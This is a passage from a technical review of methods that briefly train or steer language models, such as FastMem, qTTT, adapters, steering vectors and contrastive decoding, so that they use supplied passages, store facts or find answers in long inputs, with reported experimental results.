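Training damaged unrelated answers before it produced any recall. After 4 steps, the rank-8 adapter had damaged six unrelated answers, and the model recalled none of the codes. After 16 steps, the model recalled most of the codes, but only 14 of the 144 unrelated answers remained intact. Song and colleagues present this as a stress test, not a recommended setting. They tried nothing between 4 and 16 steps, where a better compromise may lie.

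FastMem trains for 10 to 50 passes, so we can't tell from the number of steps whether it does similar harm. Its largest step size is about a seventeenth of the one used here, though step sizes for an adapter and a full FFN are not directly comparable.

### Corrections, and keeping the sentence outside the model

Song and colleagues also tested corrections, using 24 items that each gave a code and then a sentence replacing it with a new one. After one training step, none of the three models produced either the old or the new code in any of the 72 cases. The update had not stored either code well enough for the models to produce it, so the test can't show whether training favours new information over old. It also doesn't show whether an update can override pre-training, because both codes were invented.

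The alternative was an explicit memory, a store of sentences outside the model. When a correction arrived, the program deleted the old sentence and put the new one in the prompt with the question. The models then gave only the new code in 68 of 72 cases. The other four replies, all from the 1.7B model, contained both codes. One was "revok-247, not lixume-235", which the strict scoring counts as a failure but most users would accept.

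For the original facts, a keyword search found the right sentence every time, and the 1.7B model answered all 48 questions correctly. But when Song and colleagues reworded the stored sentences and added decoys about the same subjects, a decoy came first in all 48 searches. When the store held both old and corrected sentences, the old one came first in all 24. The right sentence was nearly always among the top three, so a system that passed several results to the model, with dates, might still answer correctly, but the researchers did not test this.

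### What changes when the passage stays in the prompt

Song and colleagues' main complaint is about how people use such results. They distinguish three levels of evidence:

- **Adaptation to a text or subject.** The model predicts nearby text better or does better at the task it trained on. Dynamic evaluation and Hardt and Sun's training on similar texts belong here.
- **Signs of storage.** The correct answer becomes more probable, or the model can use some information after the text has gone.
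- **Later behaviour.** Something the model met once changes what it does afterwards, despite rewording, delay and corrections, without damaging other answers. The test must also include an explicit memory with the same information.

Of the 24 papers graded, ten had evidence at the level of adaptation or on its border with storage, and eight showed signs of storage. The other six presented tests of later behaviour for assistants with memory, not training methods that had passed such tests. One person graded the papers, so the counts are approximate, but moving the borderline papers would not put any method at the top level.

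FastMem doesn't need to reach that level, because it keeps the passage in the prompt and discards the update after the reply. So the 0 of 48 result isn't evidence that FastMem fails, but it is another reason not to infer from lower perplexity on the passage that the method works.

An update that fails on its own can still help a model that has the text. In *Locas*, Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on long dialogues and then asked the models about facts from the dialogues. They compared an ordinary temporary adapter with a side memory, which is a narrow extra FFN that runs beside each of the model's own FFNs. The table shows F1 scores on questions that need one fact.

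| Model and method | Text only | Weights only | Text plus weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, adapter | 37.3 | 5.2 | 37.7 |
| 1.7B, side memory | 37.3 | 6.8 | 41.6 |
| 4B, adapter | 41.2 | 6.3 | 41.5 |
| 4B, side memory | 41.2 | 8.2 | 47.6 |

Without the dialogue or any training on it, the models scored 5.6 and 3.8, so their weights alone held very little of the needed information. Even with the dialogue in the prompt, the side memory added 4 to 6 points. As with the swapped adapters that Pulici and colleagues tested, some of this gain may come from practice with this kind of text, which training the memory on a different dialogue would also provide.

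Using a trained update alongside the text can also make answers worse. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, trained a separate adapter on each long story and then gave the model the full story as well. Across four models and two tests, the adapter raised the score in four of eight comparisons and lowered it in the other four. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 70.2% to 64.1%.

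Smaller adapters, with a lower rank and 150 training steps instead of 250, did better. Back and colleagues trained one for each part of the story and merged the three most relevant. Using the merged adapters with the text beat using the text alone in seven of the eight comparisons. This fits the idea that a small update is enough when the text is present, but the two set-ups also differed in how they divided and combined the material.

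### How much an adapter can hold

A rank-8 adapter has enough capacity to store one code, so its failure to return the code must have another cause. Back and colleagues trained adapters of ranks 2 to 1,024 on between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of new material, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One collection was a phone book of invented names and numbers, and the other was a set of false statements, such as that Paris is in Italy. Each adapter trained for 1,500 steps, with eight examples per step.

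At any given rank, accuracy fell sharply only once the material exceeded a certain size. Higher ranks raised that limit, but with diminishing returns. The researchers measured efficiency by dividing the largest number of tokens an adapter could hold above a fixed accuracy by its number of trainable weights. Efficiency was highest at low ranks, around 4. On a phone book of 64,000 tokens, eight rank-4 adapters did better than a single rank-32 adapter with the same total number of weights, provided the system always picked the right adapter.

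The phone-book adapters trained on the same questions they were later asked, so recall was much easier for them than for Song and colleagues' models. Plain text is harder to learn from. Back and colleagues also trained adapters on the introductions of 15 recent research papers, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 0 to 10. Llama scored 3.19 after training on the original text and 5.89 after training on 40 generated questions and answers. Adding summaries, rewrites and the original text to the questions and answers raised its score to 6.82. Qwen scored higher than Llama with the original text, at 4.59, but gained less from the questions and answers, reaching 5.41.

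Adapters on the FFNs stored more facts than adapters on the attention parts, and adapters in the first 16 layers of Llama generally stored more than those in the last 16. FastMem trains an FFN, but in the last layer, which on this evidence is a poor place to store facts. This should hurt FastMem less than it would a weights-only method, because FastMem's model can read the facts from the prompt.

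### Does storing a text in the weights bias the model?

Back and colleagues tested how much information a model could store but did not measure what that information displaced. In *Latent Context Compilation*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) argue that training a model on a specific text inherently biases it and often makes it forget how to follow instructions. They consider weights suited to general knowledge that changes slowly, and a few training steps on one text a bad way to store temporary details.

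Their alternative uses an adapter only to compress the text into internal vectors, one for every 16 tokens. They then discard the adapter, and the original model reads the vectors in place of the text. They compared this with methods that store the text in the weights, using Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 5. SQuAD and the invented stories test knowledge of the text. The hard science questions in GPQA and the general requests from Alpaca are unrelated to it.

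| Condition | SQuAD | Stories | GPQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text, no training | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.24 | 3.69 |
| Text in the prompt | 3.18 | 4.36 | 0.89 | 2.88 |
| Temp-LoRA, weights only | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 1.97 |
| InfiniteICL, weights only | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.47 | 1.60 |
| Test-Time Learning, weights only | 1.05 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 3.08 |
| Compressed text | 3.01 | 4.08 | 0.80 | 2.73 |

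Putting an irrelevant text in the prompt lowered the Alpaca score by 0.81. Temp-LoRA, which trains a temporary adapter on the text, lowered it by 1.72. Test-Time Learning, the method of Hu and colleagues, also changes the weights but did less harm than putting the text in the prompt. It stored almost nothing about the stories, so the damage may depend on how strongly a method trains the weights on the text. That makes "inherently" too strong. The samples are also small, with five texts from each collection and 100 questions from each general test.

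Lu and colleagues found much less damage from the same Temp-LoRA method. After Qwen3 1.7B trained on a whole book, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 60.4% to 59.8%. The two results may be compatible, because a model can pick the right option on an exam after losing some of its ability to write a helpful reply. Lu and colleagues also used a different amount of training and a different model, a base model with no chat training to lose.

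Neither kind of test measures knowledge close to the new fact, where Wang and colleagues found the most damage. They trained models on false statements such as "The capital of Peru is Arequipa", using their labels and prompts. When asked for the false answer, the models gave it 86.5% to 96.0% of the time. But they usually failed when asked to set the statement aside and give the generally known capital, and got both questions right in only 20.0% to 36.5% of cases. They still answered 99% to 100% of unrelated questions correctly. Leaving the label out of the second question did not consistently help, so the prompt was not the main cause.

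For FastMem, this kind of damage matters more than forgetting an unrelated fact, such as the capital of Portugal. A user who supplies a passage about Peru is likely to ask about Peru, and may want the model to detect errors in the passage. Updating a model during use can also weaken its safety training.

### Limiting the damage

FastMem computes its KL penalty only on the passage, while Li and colleagues computed one on unrelated requests. Without those requests, their model could repeat the text but scored 0.0 out of 5 on questions about it, compared with 1.89 when they used 1,000 requests. They trained compressed vectors, not stored weights, so the result may not carry over to FastMem. It is still a reason to try FastMem's penalty on ordinary questions as well as on the passage.

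Lu and colleagues limit their side memory with less computation, by shrinking any of its weight vectors longer than 1. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points after training on a book, and by 0.1 with a memory eight times as wide. They varied the memory's width and starting values but not this limit, so it is unclear how much the limit helped preserve accuracy.

Training fewer weights helps some models. Wang and colleagues trained different parts of two models on plain statements, without labels, and tested them on 100 unrelated questions.

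| Part trained | 4B, recall | 4B, unrelated | 9B, recall | 9B, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last FFN | 6.1% | 100% | 4.6% | 100% |
| Last two FFNs | 4.1% | 68% | 10.2% | 100% |
| Last three FFNs | 9.1% | 43% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Last three attention parts | 9.6% | 69% | 23.9% | 100% |

Training three FFNs instead of one raised the 4B model's recall by three points but lost more than half of its unrelated answers. The 9B model lost none. This supports training a single FFN in small models, as FastMem does, and agrees with FastMem's own tests on the number of blocks. But training few weights does not always protect other answers. Song and colleagues' rank-8 adapter is far smaller than an FFN, yet sixteen steps with it ruined nine answers in ten. The training text matters too, because when Wang and colleagues used the labels and prompts, the 4B model kept at least 95% of its unrelated answers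 whichever part they trained.

Stopping training earlier protects knowledge near the new fact. When Wang and colleagues stopped at a loss of 1.0 instead of 0.1, the 27B model gave the false answer 91.0% of the time instead of 96.0%, but it got both the false and the true answer right in 55.0% of cases, up from 36.5%. Recall of invented codes fell from 75.6% to 53.3%. Weaker recall matters less for a method that keeps the passage in the prompt than for one that removes it.

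*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) updates models that plan a robot's actions and uses a form of replay to prevent forgetting. Half of its training examples are the model's current outputs for actions it has not tried. The better evidence for replay still comes from longer LoRA training. For a method that trains for a second or two on one passage, processing the replayed examples could take longer than the update.

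Only resetting the weights is certain to restore the model. Wang and colleagues reset the trained weights before each new text, much as Hardt and Sun did. But Li and colleagues point out that changing the weights for each text makes it harder to serve many users at once, because each request needs its own version of the weights.

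## Long inputs: training on the text when the model fails to find the answer in it

A model can also ignore its passage when no memorised answer competes with it. Current models accept prompts of 100,000 tokens or more, but they often fail to find the relevant sentence in that much text. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to how attention is calculated, in *Let's (Not) Just Put Things in Context*. Their remedy, like FastMem, briefly trains the model on the text, but it changes only the part of attention that controls which parts of the text the model attends to, while FastMem changes the last FFN.

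### Score dilution

An attention head gives every token in the text two vectors: a key, which the head uses to find the token, and a value, which holds the information the head passes on. (These are separate from the keys and values that some researchers see in FFNs.) At the position where the model is about to write a word, the head forms a third vector, the query. It scores each earlier token by multiplying the query with that token's key, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

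weight on token j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of i)

The sum runs over all the tokens, so each extra token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token holds the answer and its score is higher than the scores of m distracting tokens by the same gap, Δ. Then

weight on the answer = 1 / (1 + m × e^(−Δ))

The table shows this calculation for a gap of 5 and gives the gap that would keep half of the weight on the answer.

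| Distracting tokens | Weight on the answer, gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59.7% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.9% | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.15% | 11.5 |

The answer has the highest score in every row, but its weight falls almost to zero. Bansal and colleagues call this score dilution. Preventing it requires the gap between the answer's score and the other scores to grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and nothing in a fixed model ensures that it does.

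A hard distractor is a passage easily confused with the right one. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) estimated from measurements that a token from a hard distractor takes about 340 times as much attention weight as a token from an easy one. If a tenth of a long text consists of hard distractors and the rest of easy ones, the hard ones take about 97% of the weight that goes to distractors. A long text on a single subject may therefore cause more trouble than a longer one on many subjects.

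Longer reasoning does not reliably help, because the model reads the text through the same attention when it writes each reasoning token. A reasoning token can carry information from the answer only in proportion to the attention weight on the answer. Reasoning can help if one step finds the right line and copies it out, since later steps can then read the copy.

One alternative is to change the attention formula instead of the weights. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying every attention score by the logarithm of the text's length, so that the gaps between scores grow as the text gets longer.

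### Query-only test-time training

Training all of a model's weights on a long text is very expensive. Every update changes the keys and values, so the model has to process the whole text again. Bansal and colleagues estimate that one such step on 100,000 tokens costs as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. Their method, query-only test-time training or qTTT, avoids this:

1. The model reads the whole text once, and the program stores the keys and values of every token in every layer.
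2. The program picks a random span of 128 tokens from the text and computes the next-token loss on it, using the stored keys and values for everything that came before.
3. It takes a gradient step that changes only the query projections, the matrices that produce the queries.
4. After 32 such steps, the model answers the question using the adapted queries and the stored text.

The method leaves the values and the FFNs unchanged, so it has few ways to add facts to the model. It mainly changes which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the information still comes from the text in the prompt.

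To show why this should counteract dilution, Bansal and colleagues calculate what happens to a query if the loss is the negative logarithm of the weight on the answer:

new query = old query + step size × (key of the answer − average key) / √d

The average counts each key in proportion to its current weight, and d is the number of entries in each vector. In a small invented example that leaves out the division by √d, the query is (1, 1), the answer's key is (3, 0), and nine distractors share the key (0, 2). The answer scores 3 and each distractor scores 2, so the answer gets 23% of the weight. One step of size 0.1 moves the query to about (1.23, 0.85). The scores become 3.69 and 1.69, and the answer's weight rises to 45%.

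This calculation assumes a loss that identifies the answer. The loss in qTTT is next-token prediction on random spans, chosen without regard to the question. Predicting a name that occurred earlier in the text exercises the model's ability to look things up there, but the calculation does not guarantee that the queries will move towards the tokens needed to answer the question.

### Bugs in code and errors in bank logs

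Bansal and colleagues tested dilution with two tasks in which the target stays the same while the surrounding text grows. In the first, they put a one-line bug into the code of OLMo, an open language model, described the resulting fault and asked the model being tested to find the line with the bug. In the second, a log of transfers between bank accounts contains one error, such as a payment of $2,925 from an account holding $2,909. The model being tested has to name the type of error and the transaction.

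The table compares Qwen3 4B after long reasoning with the same model after qTTT. "Attention" is the share of attention on the target tokens, averaged over all heads and layers.

| Task and length in tokens | Reasoning, correct | Reasoning, attention | qTTT, correct | qTTT, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 512 | 50.0% | 0.64 | 45.7% | 0.58 |
| Code, 2,050 | 21.6% | 0.38 | 41.6% | 0.51 |
| Code, 10,000 | 10.0% | 0.12 | 20.2% | 0.35 |
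| Bank log, 512 | 36.0% | 0.46 | 28.0% | 0.42 |
| Bank log, 2,536 | 6.0% | 0.22 | 14.4% | 0.41 |
| Bank log, 9,560 | 1.0% | 0.04 | 8.4% | 0.25 |

Reasoning did better on the shortest texts, and qTTT did better on all the longer ones, where it also kept more attention on the target. But dilution can't be the only problem, because a model can attend to the right transaction and still fail to detect that the balance is wrong. When the bank log grew from 512 to 2,536 tokens, accuracy after qTTT fell by half, although attention on the target hardly changed.

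### Equal computation on longer documents

LongBench-v2 asks multiple-choice questions about long documents, conversations and code. ZeroScrolls combines questions about long texts with summaries of them. For a fair comparison, Bansal and colleagues gave the reasoning model about as much computation as the training used, according to the rule

reasoning tokens ≈ 2 × number of updates × span length

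With 32 updates on 128 tokens, this allows 8,192 reasoning tokens. The table gives average scores.

| Model | LongBench-v2: plain | Reasoning | qTTT | ZeroScrolls: plain | Reasoning | qTTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 25.4 | 26.5 | 35.1 | 18.3 | 20.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 18.4 | 23.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.3 | 42.3 | 48.8 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 34.6 |

The paper's headline gains for the 4B model, 12.6 and 14.1 points, are over plain prompting. Over reasoning with equal computation, the gains are 6.1 and 8.6 points. The plain prompting score of 27.0 on LongBench-v2 is close to guessing, since each question has four options. The gains were largest on tasks that required the model to find something. On long conversations, for example, the 4B model scored 20.5 with plain prompting, 30.8 with reasoning and 43.6 with qTTT. On meeting summaries, qTTT scored lower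 than plain prompting, 8.6 compared with 10.9.

Training is quick compared with reading the text. On one A100 processor, the 4B model took 58 seconds to read 32,000 tokens and 14 seconds to run the 32 updates. It could have generated only 341 reasoning tokens in those 14 seconds, so the comparison gave reasoning an advantage when measured by time.

Other groups have found smaller and less consistent gains. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EASE-TTT*, measured average gains of 2.9 to 5.6 points over plain prompting on three models with at most 1.7 billion weights. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, tested qTTT with four base models on RULER, a set of artificial search tasks. Three models gained less than a point on average, and the fourth lost 4.7. On medium-length LongBench-v2 questions, one model gained 0.9 points and another lost 1.4. Ouyang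 and colleagues used a single learning rate, whereas Bansal and colleagues chose the best one for each dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

### Which part of the text to train on

qTTT trains on random spans, which is a weakness because most of a long document has nothing to do with the question. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters with a version of Qwen3 4B that always reasons before answering. The model scored 40.4% on LongBench-v2 without training and 38.9% after training on random spans. Training on relevant spans picked by GPT-5.5, of about the same total length, raised the score to 45.9%. However, GPT-5.5 had seen the correct answers, so its choice of spans may have hinted at them.

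In the practical method, the model first copies out up to eight relevant spans from the text. A program then trains a LoRA adapter, applied to the query projections, on those spans for 16 steps. The model answers with the whole text still in the prompt. The table shows LongBench-v2 accuracy by text length.

| Training text | Under 64,000 tokens | 64,000 to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 30.7 |
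| Random spans, qTTT | 44.7 | 34.0 |
| Random spans, adapter | 43.6 | 34.2 |
| Whole text, in parts | 45.1 | 32.6 |
| Spans with the highest perplexity | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| Spans the model picked | 47.7 | 35.3 |

Training on random spans hurt performance on the shorter texts but helped on the longer ones, where letting the model choose the spans added about one more point. With Llama 3.1 8B and on a second benchmark, training on spans the model chose also beat no training every time, by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

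Zhu, Xu and colleagues did not try repeating the chosen spans in the prompt alongside the full text, so we can't tell how much of the gain required training and how much came from having the model search for the evidence first.

The choice of text matters for FFNs too. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a method that updates the second matrix of the FFN in six layers while the model reads, one chunk at a time. They tested it on questions about chat histories of about 115,000 tokens. Updating equally on every chunk barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, from 33.4% to 33.6%. Stronger updates on the chunks known to contain the answer raised accuracy to 37.8%, while stronger updates on the irrelevant chunks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%.

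Without that knowledge, Wu and colleagues set the strength of each update by how much probability the model's states in a chunk give to the words of the question, and reached 37.4%. This is close to 37.8% even though the top-ranked chunk contained the answer only 20% of the time, so better selection may not account for all of the gain.

Next-token training on relevant text may not help, apparently because learning to predict the text doesn't teach the model to attend to it. Yuan and colleagues select the chunks that best help a model predict the question, then train the query projections to direct 60% of the attention in one middle layer to those chunks. On HotpotQA, with the full text in the prompt each time, Qwen3 1.7B scored 30.4 without training and 36.6 with this method. Ordinary next-token training on the same chunks gave 30.5, less than the 33.4 from qTTT, which trains on random spans.

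For FastMem, these results suggest that a short passage chosen by a good search program is a better training text than a long document. They also count against choosing text by perplexity alone, since a span can have high perplexity because of its formatting or a rare name. However, an update made on text chosen for one question may not suit the next question about the same document, so the system has to train again.

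### A summary in the weights or in the prompt

Long inputs also build up when a model works as an agent, taking actions and reading the results. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested training the model during such work, using ALFWorld, a set of 140 household tasks played out in text. One task is to put two bars of soap in a bin. Without this training, Qwen3.5 9B spent 41 steps picking the soap up and putting it down again.

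Every five steps, the model wrote a short summary of its progress. In one condition, a program trained a LoRA adapter on the summary and kept the adapter until the task ended. In the other, the program added the same summary to the prompt. The model completed 54.3% of tasks with the summary in the weights and 49.3% with it in the prompt. With the summary in neither place, the model completed 51.4% according to the paper's account of this comparison, or 50.7% according to the paper's main results.

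Wang, Hao and colleagues think the added note competes for attention with the growing record of actions, while the adapter takes up no space in the input. But the two conditions also differed because the training gave less weight to phrases from earlier summaries, since training repeatedly on the same text can strengthen the loop the agent is stuck in. With ordinary training on the summaries, the success rate was 52.1%, only slightly higher than with no training. Training on the agent's own latest message worked at least as well as training on the summary, at 55.7%, so the benefit may not depend on storing what the summary contains.

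### Dilution and knowledge conflicts

None of these experiments, with documents or with agents, tests the model on text that contradicts a fact it has memorised. The closest case is a group of questions, in Wu and colleagues' test, about details that change during a chat history, but both the old and new details are in the text. Their method raised Llama's accuracy on these questions from 50.0% to 52.6%.

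Dilution is also unlikely to explain why models reject short false passages. With a gap of 5, a target among 130 tokens (about 100 words) still gets 53% of the attention weight. In the question-answering experiment described earlier, an attention head concentrated on the swapped name, but the model still gave the memorised one. Query training has little to correct in such a case, because attention is already on the swapped name. It could help when a false or updated fact lies deep in a long document, where the model has to find the fact before it can conflict with a memorised one.

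## Following the passage without training at the moment of use

Engineers can make a model follow a supplied passage without training it on each one. They can change how the model picks its words, adjust its internal state while it answers, or train it once in advance to favor the supplied text. FastMem and similar methods have to beat these alternatives to be worth their training time.

### Contrasting predictions with and without the passage

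Context-aware decoding, from *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), applies the formula of FastMem's contrastive variant to predictions made with the passage in the prompt and with the question alone. It samples the next token y from

P_final(y) ∝ P(y | passage, question) × [ P(y | passage, question) / P(y | question) ]^α

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. As before, α sets the strength of the contrast.

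*Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) gives one example in which context-aware decoding helps Llama 3.1 8B and one in which it hurts. In the first, an altered passage says that Paige O'Hara plays Captain Phasma in a *Star Wars* film. The model answered from memory with Gwendoline Christie, and context-aware decoding changed this to Paige O'Hara. In the second, an unaltered cast list reads "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice", and the question is who plays Zoey. The model answered correctly, but context-aware decoding changed its answer to "Zooey Rice".

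The table gives invented probabilities for the first word of each answer, with α at 1. The remaining probability goes to other words.

| First word | With passage | Question alone | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwendoline (memory) | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60²/0.90 = 0.40 |
| Paige (passage) | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.35²/0.001 = 122.5 |
| Rashida (both) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80²/0.70 = 0.91 |
| Zooey (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15²/0.01 = 2.25 |

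When the model's memory agrees with the passage, the right answer is likely even without the passage, so the ratio barely raises its score. Other words from the passage, which the model would never have produced on its own, gain a lot and can overtake the right answer.

Lee and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on six chat models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. Two of their five tests, NQ-SWAP and FaithEval, use false passages. FaithEval is multiple-choice, and its passages support a wrong option. The other three tests, Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA, use ordinary passages. The method raised the average score on false passages by 7.8 points and lowered it on ordinary ones by 2.1. On ordinary passages, it turned 7.1% of the models' correct answers into wrong ones, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in score, 6.2 points.

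### Separating the instruction from the passage

The prompt with the question alone lacks two parts of the full prompt, the passage and the instruction to use it. Lee and colleagues changed one part at a time. They either replaced the instruction with one that tells the model to use its own knowledge and ignore the passage, or replaced the passage with one that belongs to another question.

Changing the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's original answer more than reversing the instruction did, with a median ratio of 22. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage conflicted with the model's memory. For the same questions, the instruction's effect was 59% smaller with the original passages than with the swapped ones, while the passage's effect was only 31% smaller. Amplifying the instruction should therefore do less harm when the passage and the model's memory agree.

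Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, gives each contrast its own strength:

score(y) = log P(y) + γ_D × [log P(y) − log P_D(y)] + γ_E × [log P(y) − log P_E(y)]

P comes from the full prompt, P_D from the prompt with the opposite instruction, and P_E from the prompt with the wrong passage. Lee and colleagues set γ_D to 1 and γ_E to 0.5 for all models. If γ_D is 0 and P_E comes from the question alone, the formula becomes context-aware decoding.

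In the cast-list example, suppose the wrong passage gives the same probabilities as the question alone, and the opposite instruction gives "Rashida" 0.82 and "Zooey" 0.12. The weights are then 0.80 × (0.80/0.82) × √(0.80/0.70) = 0.83 for "Rashida" and 0.15 × (0.15/0.12) × √(0.15/0.01) = 0.73 for "Zooey", so the right name still has the higher weight. In the other case, if the opposite instruction gives "Gwendoline" 0.85 and "Paige" 0.10, "Paige" still has the higher weight, 22.9 to 0.35.

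The new method raised scores by 7.2 points on false passages and by 0.8 on ordinary ones, where it made only 3.7% of the right answers wrong. The 0.8 is misleading because it comes mostly from Mistral 7B, which gained 7.0 points. Mistral tends to reply in full sentences, and the method shortens its replies, which raises F1. Four of the other five models lost between 0.2 and 1.7 points on ordinary passages. The average loss across those five was about 0.4 points, compared with 2.6 for context-aware decoding. On the larger Qwen3 32B, scores on ordinary passages fell from 82.3 to 80.1 with the new method and to 76.7 with context-aware decoding.

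Factorized decoding still helps when the models are given a stricter instruction. Telling them to follow the passage even if it contradicts their prior knowledge raised their scores by 3.4 points on NQ-SWAP and 1.2 on FaithEval. Factorized decoding added another 6.5 and 7.3 points.

On Qwen3 8B, the three parallel runs took 3.1 times as long as ordinary generation. If the same ratio held for Llama 3 8B, FastMem would make up its training time against this method after about 14 tokens of the answer, half as many as it needs against context-aware decoding. Lee and colleagues tested only short answers. Contrastive methods also need the model's probabilities for every possible next token, so a user cannot apply them to a service that returns only text.

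### Adding a direction to the internal state

A model's internal state is also open to adjustment. Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFocus*, add one fixed vector to the state of one layer while the model writes. They compute the vector in advance from 1,501 NQ-SWAP items:

v = average of [ h(instruction, passage, question) − h(question) ]

Here h is the state at the last token of the prompt, in a layer at least about a third of the way up the network. Averaging largely cancels out the individual names and leaves what the states share when the model has a passage and an instruction to use it. During the answer, the program adds 2 × v to the state at every new token. Zheng and colleagues used a similar average to compute their vectors for the adapter and the prompt. Those vectors also changed which source a model followed.

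Both parts of the contrast, the passage and the instruction, help the model follow the passage. On NQ-SWAP, Llama 3.1 8B followed it in 55.5% of cases without a vector, 67.0% with a vector that isolated the passage, 64.0% with one that isolated the instruction, and 75.4% with the combined vector.

Anand and colleagues also ran rival methods on the same model and questions. The table gives the percentage of faithful answers on the three parts of ConFiQA: single facts, chains with one false fact, and chains in which every fact is false. COIECD is a variant of context-aware decoding that checks each token for signs of conflict. The "Bob" prompt presents the passage as something Bob said and asks what the answer is in Bob's opinion.

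| Method | Plain, single | Plain, one false | Plain, all false | Bob, single | Bob, one false | Bob, all false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 30.2 | 12.5 | 70.4 | 36.9 | 30.0 |
| COIECD | 35.5 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
| Context-DPO | 58.4 | 57.5 | 46.3 | 81.1 | 59.8 | 59.1 |
| ContextFocus | 70.9 | 54.5 | 53.3 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 48.6 |

Rewording the prompt helped as much as the steering vector on single facts. The vector helped far more on chains, though combining it with the Bob prompt lowered the score by about five points. Context-DPO, which trains the model in advance, was the best method on every part once the prompt mentioned Bob.

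The Bob prompt does not work reliably, though. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Bi and colleagues found that it lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 35.8% to 32.7%, while Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, found that it raised the same model's score from 26.2% to 66.2%. *ParamMute* also tested the prompt on true passages that contradicted the model's mistaken memory, where it lowered the share of correct answers from 63.4% to 55.6%, averaged over six collections.

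Steering adds almost no computation per token. Llama's replies took 1.25 seconds with steering and 1.91 seconds without it, but only because the steered replies were half as long. Replies with COIECD took 5.00 seconds. Computing the steering vector is a one-time step that took about 13 minutes.

Steering too strongly makes answers less faithful. On 1,000 single-fact questions, the share of faithful answers rose from 36% without steering to 71% at the usual multiplier of 2, then fell to 57% at 3 and 24% at 4, where more than half of the replies were visibly repetitive.

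Anand and colleagues tested only questions with conflicts, so the effect of steering on ordinary questions is unknown. One of their examples suggests a drawback. The passage describes the first Harry Potter book, and the user asks about the prophecy in the fifth. The unsteered model answers from memory, while the steered one replies that the text contains no prophecy. That reply is right for an assistant confined to its documents, but relying only on the passage would give a poor answer to a question that also needs the model's memory, such as the one about the ambassador's sport.

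### Running the model twice to adjust attention heads

Li and colleagues designed JuICE around their finding that an attention head's role depends on the prompt and on changes to other heads. It works as follows:

1. A program scales each head's output up or down on four examples and records how the probability of the desired answer changes.
2. It discards any head whose adjustment does harm on some kind of conflict and keeps the few with the largest benefit, typically five.
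3. The model processes the prompt normally, and the program saves the outputs of those heads.
4. The model processes the prompt again, and the program adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads.

The saved outputs predate all the changes, so they give a steadier direction for the adjustment. The table shows accuracy on NQ-SWAP for three base models.

| Model | None | Instruction | Context-aware decoding | One run | JuICE |
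|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 38.7 | 40.9 | 56.9 | 38.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 24.5 | 39.6 | 29.8 | 29.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.5 | 35.3 |

The second run clearly helps, but on Llama 3 8B the full method beat context-aware decoding by only 0.6 points and a plain instruction by 1.9. JuICE's larger average lead across five tests comes in large part from one test, in which the model completes a proverb with an unusual ending. On that test, JuICE raised Llama 3 8B's score from 24.5% to 75.4%, compared with 33.1% for context-aware decoding. These are base models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the method would work on the chat versions that FastMem uses.

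JuICE can also steer a model towards its memory instead of the passage, which no method that trains on the passage is designed to do. With detailed false passages in the prompt, Llama 3 8B gave the true answer 0.4% of the time unaided and 84.7% with JuICE. On prompts without a false passage, the same steering raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.5%. Li and colleagues' main results don't include a similar check for steering towards the passage. JuICE runs the model twice, which roughly doubles the computation.

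### Switching off feed-forward networks

If FFNs hold much of a model's factual knowledge, silencing some of them might make the model rely more on the passage. To choose which FFNs to silence, Huang and colleagues collected answers that Llama 3 8B gave consistently without a passage, then compared each with a passage containing the right answer. They measured the share of active key-value pairs in every FFN. In layers 20 to 29 of the 32, this share was higher for answers that contradicted the passage than for answers that agreed with it.

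These answers were also wrong, so part of the difference may separate wrong answers from right ones rather than memory from reading. ParamMute nevertheless switches off the FFNs in the eight layers with the largest difference. It then trains a LoRA adapter on about 32,600 question-and-passage examples, using two losses with equal weight:

loss 1 = −log P(answer | question, passage)
loss 2 = max( 0, margin − log P(answer | question, passage) + log P(answer | question) )

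Loss 1 rewards the correct answer. Loss 2 is zero only if the passage raises that answer's natural log probability by at least a margin that grows from 1 to 5 during training. At a margin of 5, the answer has to be about 148 times as likely with the passage as without it.

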